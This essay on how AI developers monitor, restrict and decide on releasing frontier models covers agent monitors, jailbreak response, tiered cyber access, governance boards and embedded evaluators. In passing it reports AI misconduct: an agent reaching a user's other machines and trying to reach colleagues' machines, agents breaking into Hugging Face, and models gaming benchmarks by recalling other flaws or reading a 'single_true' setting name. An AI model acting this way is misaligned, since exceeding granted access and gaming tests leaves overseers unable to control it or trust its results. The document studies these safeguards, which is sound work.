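OpenAI leaves out the Chat Completions API because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. The gap in the third row is more important, since an agent may keep working until the customer acts on the alert.

Even where the system can stop an agent, it may do so too late, because the monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for approval. Requiring approval would be safer but would slow every task. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that an action may have finished before the monitor reacts, and that stopping a request does not undo the action. It therefore tells them to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

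The GitHub post is an example of an effect that a pause can't reverse. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it to set new records. That was fairly harmless, but a pause also couldn't undo the leak of a password or a patient's medical file.

### Being able to respond

A developer isn't ready to release a model until it has hired enough people to respond to alerts at any hour, because an alert is useless if nobody can act on it. OpenAI's internal monitor pages three teams. Keeping one person from each team awake at all times means covering 504 hours a week, which takes about 13 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

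These people also need a practised way of fixing new jailbreaks. For Astra, OpenAI promised a rapid-response programme that runs day and night. Outside testers send the company a full record of each successful attack so that staff can reproduce it and add a safeguard. Staff then repeat old attacks on later versions, because a change that fixes one weakness can reopen another.

Some problems will take longer to fix than the company can safely wait, so it needs to be able to restrict the model, for example by applying stricter settings to some accounts, turning off a tool or limiting access to vetted customers. If that is not enough, it has to return users to an older model or shut the new one down. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 because it had an earlier version to restore. A company that has already moved all its chips to the new model may have to choose between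 leaving a faulty product running and cutting everyone off.

When a business uses Astra through the API, its own software may be carrying out the agent's instructions, so blocking the model does not necessarily stop actions already under way. OpenAI tells these customers not to send further actions or automatically retry the task after an error. The launch therefore also depends on clear documentation and on customers following it.

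A developer can test part of this before release by replaying old incidents. OpenAI did this for its long-running model, recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of failure.

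### What monitoring cannot reach

Abuse monitoring requires a company to examine what its users write, and some customers have good reasons to refuse this. A hospital, for example, may not want a software company to keep its patients' details. OpenAI offers eligible API customers "zero data retention", which means it does not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing, and its staff cannot review them.

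The promise of zero data retention (ZDR) conflicts directly with the search for misuse across many conversations. *OpenAI Previews 'Private Safety Processing' for ZDR Customers* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the company's attempted solution, in which automated systems look for risks across related interactions while the promise stays in force. This may work well for patterns that a machine can recognise, but it can't replace an investigator who reads an account's messages and then visits a suspicious website. The privacy also means that OpenAI cannot give customers a detailed explanation when the misalignment monitor ends one of their conversations.

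False alarms limit how sensitive the monitoring can be, as they do with classifiers. OpenAI warned that they might affect long-running agent tasks and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a ten-hour job is stopped, an API customer may lose the conversation behind it, because the conversation can't be resumed. If this happens often, customers will move to a less closely monitored model. But a higher threshold for raising an alarm lets more bad behaviour through, and OpenAI already accepts that the monitor may miss some.

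A developer that publishes its model's weights can do none of this, because it has no accounts to ban and no way to pause an agent. A business that hosts the model for others can monitor its own customers, but an abuser can run a private copy, so the developer has to show that the model is safe enough to release without monitoring.

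## How do policies and tiered access decide who may use what?

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It is the public version of the rules that classifiers, monitors and human reviewers enforce. The developer needs it well before release, because staff can't label training examples or decide whom to ban until they know what is forbidden.

### Writing the rules

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company writes its policy. Staff consider how likely a misuse is, how far it could spread, and what kind of harm it would do. Outside experts in subjects such as terrorism and child safety then give the model difficult prompts and compare its answers with the policy. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner directing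 people with election questions to a reliable source.

Some rules ban a use outright, while others allow it on conditions. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a business may build an app that recommends doses of medicine, but a qualified person must review each recommendation before a patient relies on it, and the business must disclose that it used AI. An app that only explains how a drug works needs no reviewer. Similar conditions apply in law, credit, housing and hiring. Where the law allows, an insurer can pay a claim on the model's recommendation alone, but a person must review any recommendation to reject a claim. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also require human review before a customer automates high-stakes decisions.

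Neither company can easily check whether a doctor read the recommendation, because the review happens on the customer's premises. In these fields, the rule mostly determines who is responsible when something goes wrong.

OpenAI forbids customers from using its services for sexual or violent role-play with minors, or to promote unhealthy dieting to them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor did. Those limits help only if the system is told, or correctly infers, that the user is under 18.

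The developer must also choose its customers. Anthropic serves only certain regions and forbids customers from giving access to people elsewhere. OpenAI reviews national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses before it allows them. Anthropic can negotiate different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

### One request, from policy to answer

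Anthropic forbids people to look for vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner", but allows research on systems they own or have permission to test. A hospital's security team may therefore ask Claude to find a flaw in its own patient-records program, but a criminal may not make the same request.

A classifier can't apply this rule, because it can't tell who owns the hospital's servers. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after its suspension, it published the more specific rules that its cyber classifiers were meant to follow. They sort requests into four categories, which would apply to the records program roughly like this:

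| Request | Category | Intended response from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw that the team has already identified | Benign | Allow |
| Look for flaws that other models or tools could find | Low-risk dual use | Often allow, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Look for flaws that other widely available models can't find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Write a working exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |
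| Write ransomware to lock the records | Prohibited | Block |

Anthropic's staff can turn these categories into examples for training the model and the classifiers. The policy depends on permission, but the classifier decides by the type of task and how much the model adds to what people can already do. The hospital's own staff therefore can't get a working exploit, although the policy allows it, and a stranger looking for an easy flaw may get help that the policy forbids.

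Anthropic accepts that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. It also says that context separates a real attack from a legitimate penetration test, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. It expected to block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it could trust.

The line between the second and third rows also moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but today it would add nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic therefore has to keep checking what its competitors' models can find to apply its rule.

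Other models follow simpler rules. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for flaws but not compiled programs, according to SecurityWeek. This may work as a rough substitute for checking permission, since companies have their own source code and intruders often have only the compiled program. But it doesn't help the classifier judge requests about the hospital's program, because anyone can download that program's source code. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw.

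### From approving applications to checking people

OpenAI used to review each application that developers built on GPT-3, but the change log in its usage policies shows that it phased this out. In February 2021 it was still ruling on particular kinds of product, and clarified that it did not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts. From October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register their applications, and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

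ChatGPT opened to the public three weeks later. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use for a reviewer to approve, so the old method would have been a poor fit anyway. But by dropping registration, OpenAI also lost a simple way to learn what its customers were building.

Much of the checking passed to those customers. OpenAI advises developers to make their users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. It leaves the choice to the developer, who may lose sign-ups by asking.

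In 2026 some of the riskiest uses again required approval, but OpenAI and Anthropic now mainly review the customer instead of the application. To get fewer restrictions on security work, an individual applying to OpenAI must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

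An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return and gives investigators a name, but it can't show what an applicant intends to do. The security key guards against a thief getting into a vetted person's account with a stolen password.

### The 2026 cyber programmes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now run tiered access for cybersecurity, in which vetted defenders get abilities that the public doesn't.

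OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* later reported plans to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, which has two tiers. In Daybreak Blue, some general models refuse fewer defensive requests, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, exploit development and specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. The hospital could apply for Blue, but would need Red to get its working exploit. The standard safeguards apply even to approved users until they switch Daybreak on.

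Two days before it released Astra in September, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". It planned to give advanced cyber access to a small group of testers first and then to Daybreak Blue. By late 2026, Blue members still faced the standard safeguards on both Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on either model required Red approval. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals to Blue members for Astra.

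Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and announced about 150 new members. Anthropic also wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to make such a model generally available.

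Anthropic could still release Fable 5 to the public a week later because it blocked most dual-use cyber work on that model, regardless of who asked.

The latest Mythos and Fable still share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so vetting determines only which safeguards apply to a customer.

In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 to it. It is moving Glasswing members into the highest tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction.

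Google also began with a restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had published no selection criteria. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which gives partners a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to use with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners and lists the groups that Google prioritizes. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

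| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, but not Astra | Most existing safeguards; internal use on authorised systems only |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development and specialised models | Stronger verification; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
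| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and testing whether flaws are real | Identity checks and, by default, data retention |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development | Evidence of testing work, staff background checks and controlled devices |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Review of each organisation with the US government, plus tighter device security |
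| Google Fairwind | Governments, critical infrastructure operators and core technology platforms first | A specialised cyber model | Background checks, tracking of staff use and no resale |

CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presented Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos. That contrast has since weakened, as both companies now accept individuals for defensive work and generally reserve exploit development for organisations. Anthropic offers individuals its Mythos models, while OpenAI doesn't give Blue members its specialised models.

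### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's request

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, states that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and that it had told the government about their participation. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) also reported, citing the company, that customers needed government clearance.

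OpenAI complied because it saw the preview as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. But it objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

The restriction lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI approval after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The request is beyond doubt, but it is less clear whether OpenAI could have refused it. Earlier that month, a government directive had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate.

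OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards would interfere with legitimate users' normal work. Twenty trusted partners could report some unnecessary blocks, but they were a poor sample of the students, small firms and independent researchers who would get access later.

### Does tiered access help defenders?

The main argument for tiered access is that defenders need time. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. With early access, the maker of a hospital's records program could find and repair its worst flaws before criminals have a similar tool. The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that early access produces useful work, but they don't show how much safer anyone became, because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a patch and hospitals install it.

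Tiering also limits the number of people who could misuse the strongest abilities, and makes them easier to identify. But those people face weaker safeguards, so each vetting failure is more serious. Suppose a programme has 200 member organisations, each with a 0.5% chance per year that a dishonest employee or an intruder misuses its access. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one misuse in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

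The figures are invented, but they illustrate why approval can't be the last check. Anthropic keeps data from the programme by default to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time. It also requires members to replace their API keys, the codes that let their software use a model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

The objection to tiering is that it gives a few companies power over everyone else's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that defenders used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on access to models. A security firm that gets Mythos can offer its clients something a rejected competitor can't. The company deciding who gets access may also sell security products, as Anthropic does.

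Large organisations also have an advantage when they apply. For Red Team Access, a company's internal team can show a security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic has a route for small testing firms, but they need a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. In late 2026, high demand was making reviews take longer than the two-week target, so a new firm could lose a contract while it waited.

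Independent researchers have a harder problem because they often need a working exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw matters. They can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but only the higher tiers allow exploit development. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had begun blocking exploit work it had allowed days earlier. The report relied on researchers' complaints on social media, so it doesn't establish how many people were affected, but it shows how a rule change can interrupt legitimate work before researchers can apply for an exception.

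Honest applicants may also fail for reasons they can't change. Anthropic considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but a hospital in a country that Anthropic distrusts needs protection from ransomware as much as any other hospital.

Developers can reduce the unfairness by sharing the model's results more widely than the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. A hospital with no security specialists might benefit more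 from the scans and patches than from direct access, because it needs its software fixed and has nobody to write an exploit. But independent researchers who have to prove that a flaw is real still need a model that will write the exploit.

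## Which teams do the work, and who can stop a release?

Several teams build a model's safeguards, monitors and access rules, which must all work together by launch day. The people who train the model rarely write its usage policy or investigate people who misuse it. A senior executive, who is usually also responsible for the company's revenue, then decides whether the model and its safeguards are ready for release.

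### The teams and their hand-offs

Companies divide this work differently and reorganise often. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave a dedicated team a formal role in overseeing safety measures, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. By May 2026 OpenAI was also naming its heads of safety systems, security, compliance and legal affairs among the people who could propose changes to its governance rules. The jobs themselves are much alike from one developer to the next:

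| Team | What it hands on | What must wait for the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Research and alignment | Early versions for testing, then the trained model | Last checks on the model's behaviour |
| Policy | Rules and worked examples, for trainers and classifier engineers | Rules for abilities nobody expected |
| Dangerous-capability testing | A finding on which thresholds the model has crossed | The deciding round of tests |
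| Safety systems engineering | Classifiers, detectors and monitors, for red-teamers to attack | Detectors that read the model's internal activity; final tuning |
| Red-teaming | Attacks that engineers can reproduce and fix | Attacks on the complete product |
| Abuse investigation | Real cases of misuse, for policy staff and engineers | Evidence of how people abuse this model |
| Security | Protected weights and isolated test environments | Very little, since training already needs them |
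| Legal | Contract terms and the reports that laws require | The final reports |
| Product | A launch date, a list of features and the intended customers | Settings that depend on test results |

Much of this work can start months before a release. OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, before a formal finding that it has. It expects most releases to reuse protections from earlier ones. Testers can also work on unfinished versions. More than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o in 2024, and OpenAI used the weaknesses they found in early versions to build tests for later ones.

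A company has to base its release decision on dangerous-capability tests of the model it will actually release, because further training can add abilities. Red-teamers can't attack the complete product until it is assembled. The engineers or the training team then have to address each serious vulnerability the red-teamers find, and if the fix changes the model itself, some earlier test results no longer apply.

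OpenAI gives its decision-makers the results in two reports. The Capabilities Report compiles the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Safeguards Report covers the protections and the remaining risk.

Because these steps depend on one another, a late model reduces the time for safety work more than for anything else. Suppose a company expects its final model on 1 May and has announced a launch on 1 June. After training ends, engineers need 7 days to build new detectors, red-teamers need 10 days to attack the product, fixes and repeat tests take 5 days, and writing and reviewing the reports takes 3. The total of 25 days fits the schedule. If training finishes two weeks late, only 17 days remain. The company must then delay the launch or cut 8 days from the remaining work, nearly all of which is safety work.

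### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives, such as stronger protections or narrower access. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.

OpenAI's advisory group can't block a release. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group. The framework gives the group no power to "filibuster", so members who doubted a model could not delay its release by refusing to finish their review. Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI documents the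 group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so there is a record if the chief executive overrules the group.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but when the board created it in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, and Fortune (2024) noted that his place on the committee might draw scrutiny. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

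The committee's power grew again in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit. Under the terms described by Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the restructuring, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require protections, up to halting a release. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

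Kolter has testified in court that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that somebody other than OpenAI's chief executive can stop a release, though neither he nor the company has given details of when or why the delays happened.

Not For Private Gain gives reasons to doubt that the committee can do the job well. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no sign that it had its own staff. All the members except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they were overseeing decisions they might have helped to make. In September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, added Paul Christiano to the committee. He had worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting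 observer, which partly answers the complaint about members serving on both bodies.

A committee like this also depends on others to tell it when something is wrong. On 27 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since made a pause the default when staff can't clear a serious alert. This lets on-call teams stop work, while the Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a launch.

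### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the joint board

Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making its safety policy work. Under the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then had to report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of its directors. The company kept the role when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

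A decision that needs two people gives each of them something close to a veto, so on paper Anthropic's safety side is stronger than OpenAI's advisory group. But the officer Anthropic appointed in 2024, Jared Kaplan, is a co-founder and the chief scientist, so he has as much reason as anyone to want the company to succeed. The trust's power is indirect, since it can change who sits on the board but does not approve launches.

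The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allows general release of a model that has reached a Critical level only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. That body can block a release, at least on paper, but the framework doesn't name it. The company has described two internal councils. One, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends protections against the risks of very advanced AI. The other, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Outsiders can't easily tell how often either council has refused anything.

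Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and sells its models, had a say in releases through the Deployment Safety Board, whose members came from both companies. The board was supposed to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. OpenAI therefore shared the power to block a release with an outside company, though Microsoft was hardly neutral, since it wanted the models for its own products. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework give the board no role.

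### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before GPT-4's release, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4 without the joint board's approval. Its source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He also said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the new Bing more widely.

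Microsoft at first denied that the test in India had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that a small test had mixed Bing's results with results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident. An employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had brought it up, according to a 2025 extract from the biography of Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

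The test was small, and no one has shown that it harmed anybody. But it was a basic failure, because the joint board can't refuse a model that nobody submits to it. A stronger veto would have made no difference, but a system that blocked public access to a new model until someone recorded an approval would have helped.

### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, was one of the first models released under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had compressed the tests for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet the launch date. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The Post also reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model would pass.

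OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Eight days after the launch, before the Post's story, it had promised to add time for safety testing before major releases.

The test results were probably right, since almost a year later OpenAI still judged that none of its models, even without safeguards, could pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cyberattacks. But the order of events is worrying. If a company sets the release date before testing, testers know that a bad result will upset everyone's plans, and they have no time to investigate an ambiguous one. OpenAI's rules did not prevent this, because they specified which tests to run but set no minimum time for running them.

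### The end of the Superalignment team

On 14 May, the day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He and Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike left too, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it.

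OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The board created its Safety and Security Committee two weeks later.

The team did not approve releases, so its loss removed no formal check on the next model, but it did remove senior people who could argue for safety research when others wanted the same chips. The effect of such a loss comes years later, when a developer needs a way to check a much stronger model and nobody has invented one. Departures have continued. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced he was leaving days before the attack on Hugging Face.

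### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 72-hour offer

Anthropic faced the same choice in February 2025. Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff told Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that without the right safeguards the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The company was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and its competitors were rushing to release their own models.

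According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the frontier red team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, was then at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. Its members took over a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and began testing, with Amodei on a video call. They offered to work through the nights, finish in 72 hours and keep the release date. By his own account, Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job", and gave them more time.

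After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful".

The testers offered to rush, although nobody had told them to. Staff who know what a launch is worth may put pressure on themselves, so a right to object isn't much use unless a manager also makes delay acceptable. Amodei did so here, but much of the evidence for that is his own favourable account. The outcome also depended on one person's decision under pressure, since a different chief executive could have accepted the offer without breaking any rule.

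Amodei has since made larger decisions of this kind. At the end of November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was postponing a model's release and limiting its employees' use of the model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Until then, developers had mostly given outsiders a model to test for a limited time or a document to review, though some went further. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI that autumn with a colleague from Redwood Research. New vulnerabilities were found at both companies.

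Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the new arrangement had begun with METR. The company is also working with SecureBio, the non-profit that tested Astra's biology safeguards, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them report their conclusions.

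Six METR employees have received equipment and desks from Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such access lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and question staff directly. They could therefore notice a compressed test schedule as it happens, which an outsider who receives only the finished model can't do.

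METR's right to publish has also become stronger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact only information that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered to METR's findings.

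METR has disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

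The November review also showed that Anthropic's public report differed from its private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public report said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public sentence was defensible but would have given readers the wrong impression, and only someone who had seen both versions could point this out.

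Readers still can't check METR's work. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, answered on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She refused to give the committee the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

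The evaluators have no power to prevent a release. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also doubts its independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't remove them.

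Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless. Publicity can hurt a company that sells itself as careful, and METR has used it. But publicity is slow. METR's view that the July models might have crossed a warning threshold came out nearly four months later, when it could influence only future decisions.

Paying evaluators while keeping them independent is another difficulty. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic admits that there is no settled way to fund this work, and it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so finding that a leading model is unsafe could hurt that business.

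Even a fully independent evaluator may need more than access. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 study of the GPT-2 release and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor checks claims against a standard, but companies rarely make precise claims about loss of control, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Cotra wants much more of the evidence made public so that other experts can debate it and standards can develop, whereas Anthropic's redactions keep some of it private.

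In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators a central part of a law on frontier AI. He has also suggested that Congress let a federal centre decide when a company must pause. With legal backing, evaluators could keep their access after an unwelcome report, and their findings would reach someone able to act on them. For now, an evaluator who thinks a launch is a mistake can tell Anthropic's managers, but if they go ahead anyway, the evaluator can only write about it afterwards.

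## How can anyone tell whether a model is ready?

An evaluator inside a company still has to decide what would count as evidence that a model is ready, and no single test is enough. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because it contains nearly every kind of evidence developers use, and some of the results conflict.

### Fixed tests and old jailbreaks

A fixed test set is a list of prompts or tasks that a developer gives to one model after another, such as the jailbreak prompts on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because developers fill it with hard cases. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns readers not to take the error rates as typical.

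Fixed tests also become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI suspected that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the score, so it built a replacement test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. A biology test failed for a different reason. The model had to pick working proteins from sets of five without being told how many worked, but some interim versions of the model inferred the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test.

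Safety training can make a model look less able than it is. On 60 questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The higher figure is an upper bound on what the model knows, which a reviewer needs when deciding whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

Astra also passed regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks, and systematic variations on those attacks produced no working exploit on the benchmark. A model that fails such a test clearly isn't ready, but passing proves much less, because an attacker who learns that one jailbreak no longer works will try another.

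### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 independent tests it is given. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million attempts.

In general, n clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/n. To show that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, a developer needs about three million clean tests. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

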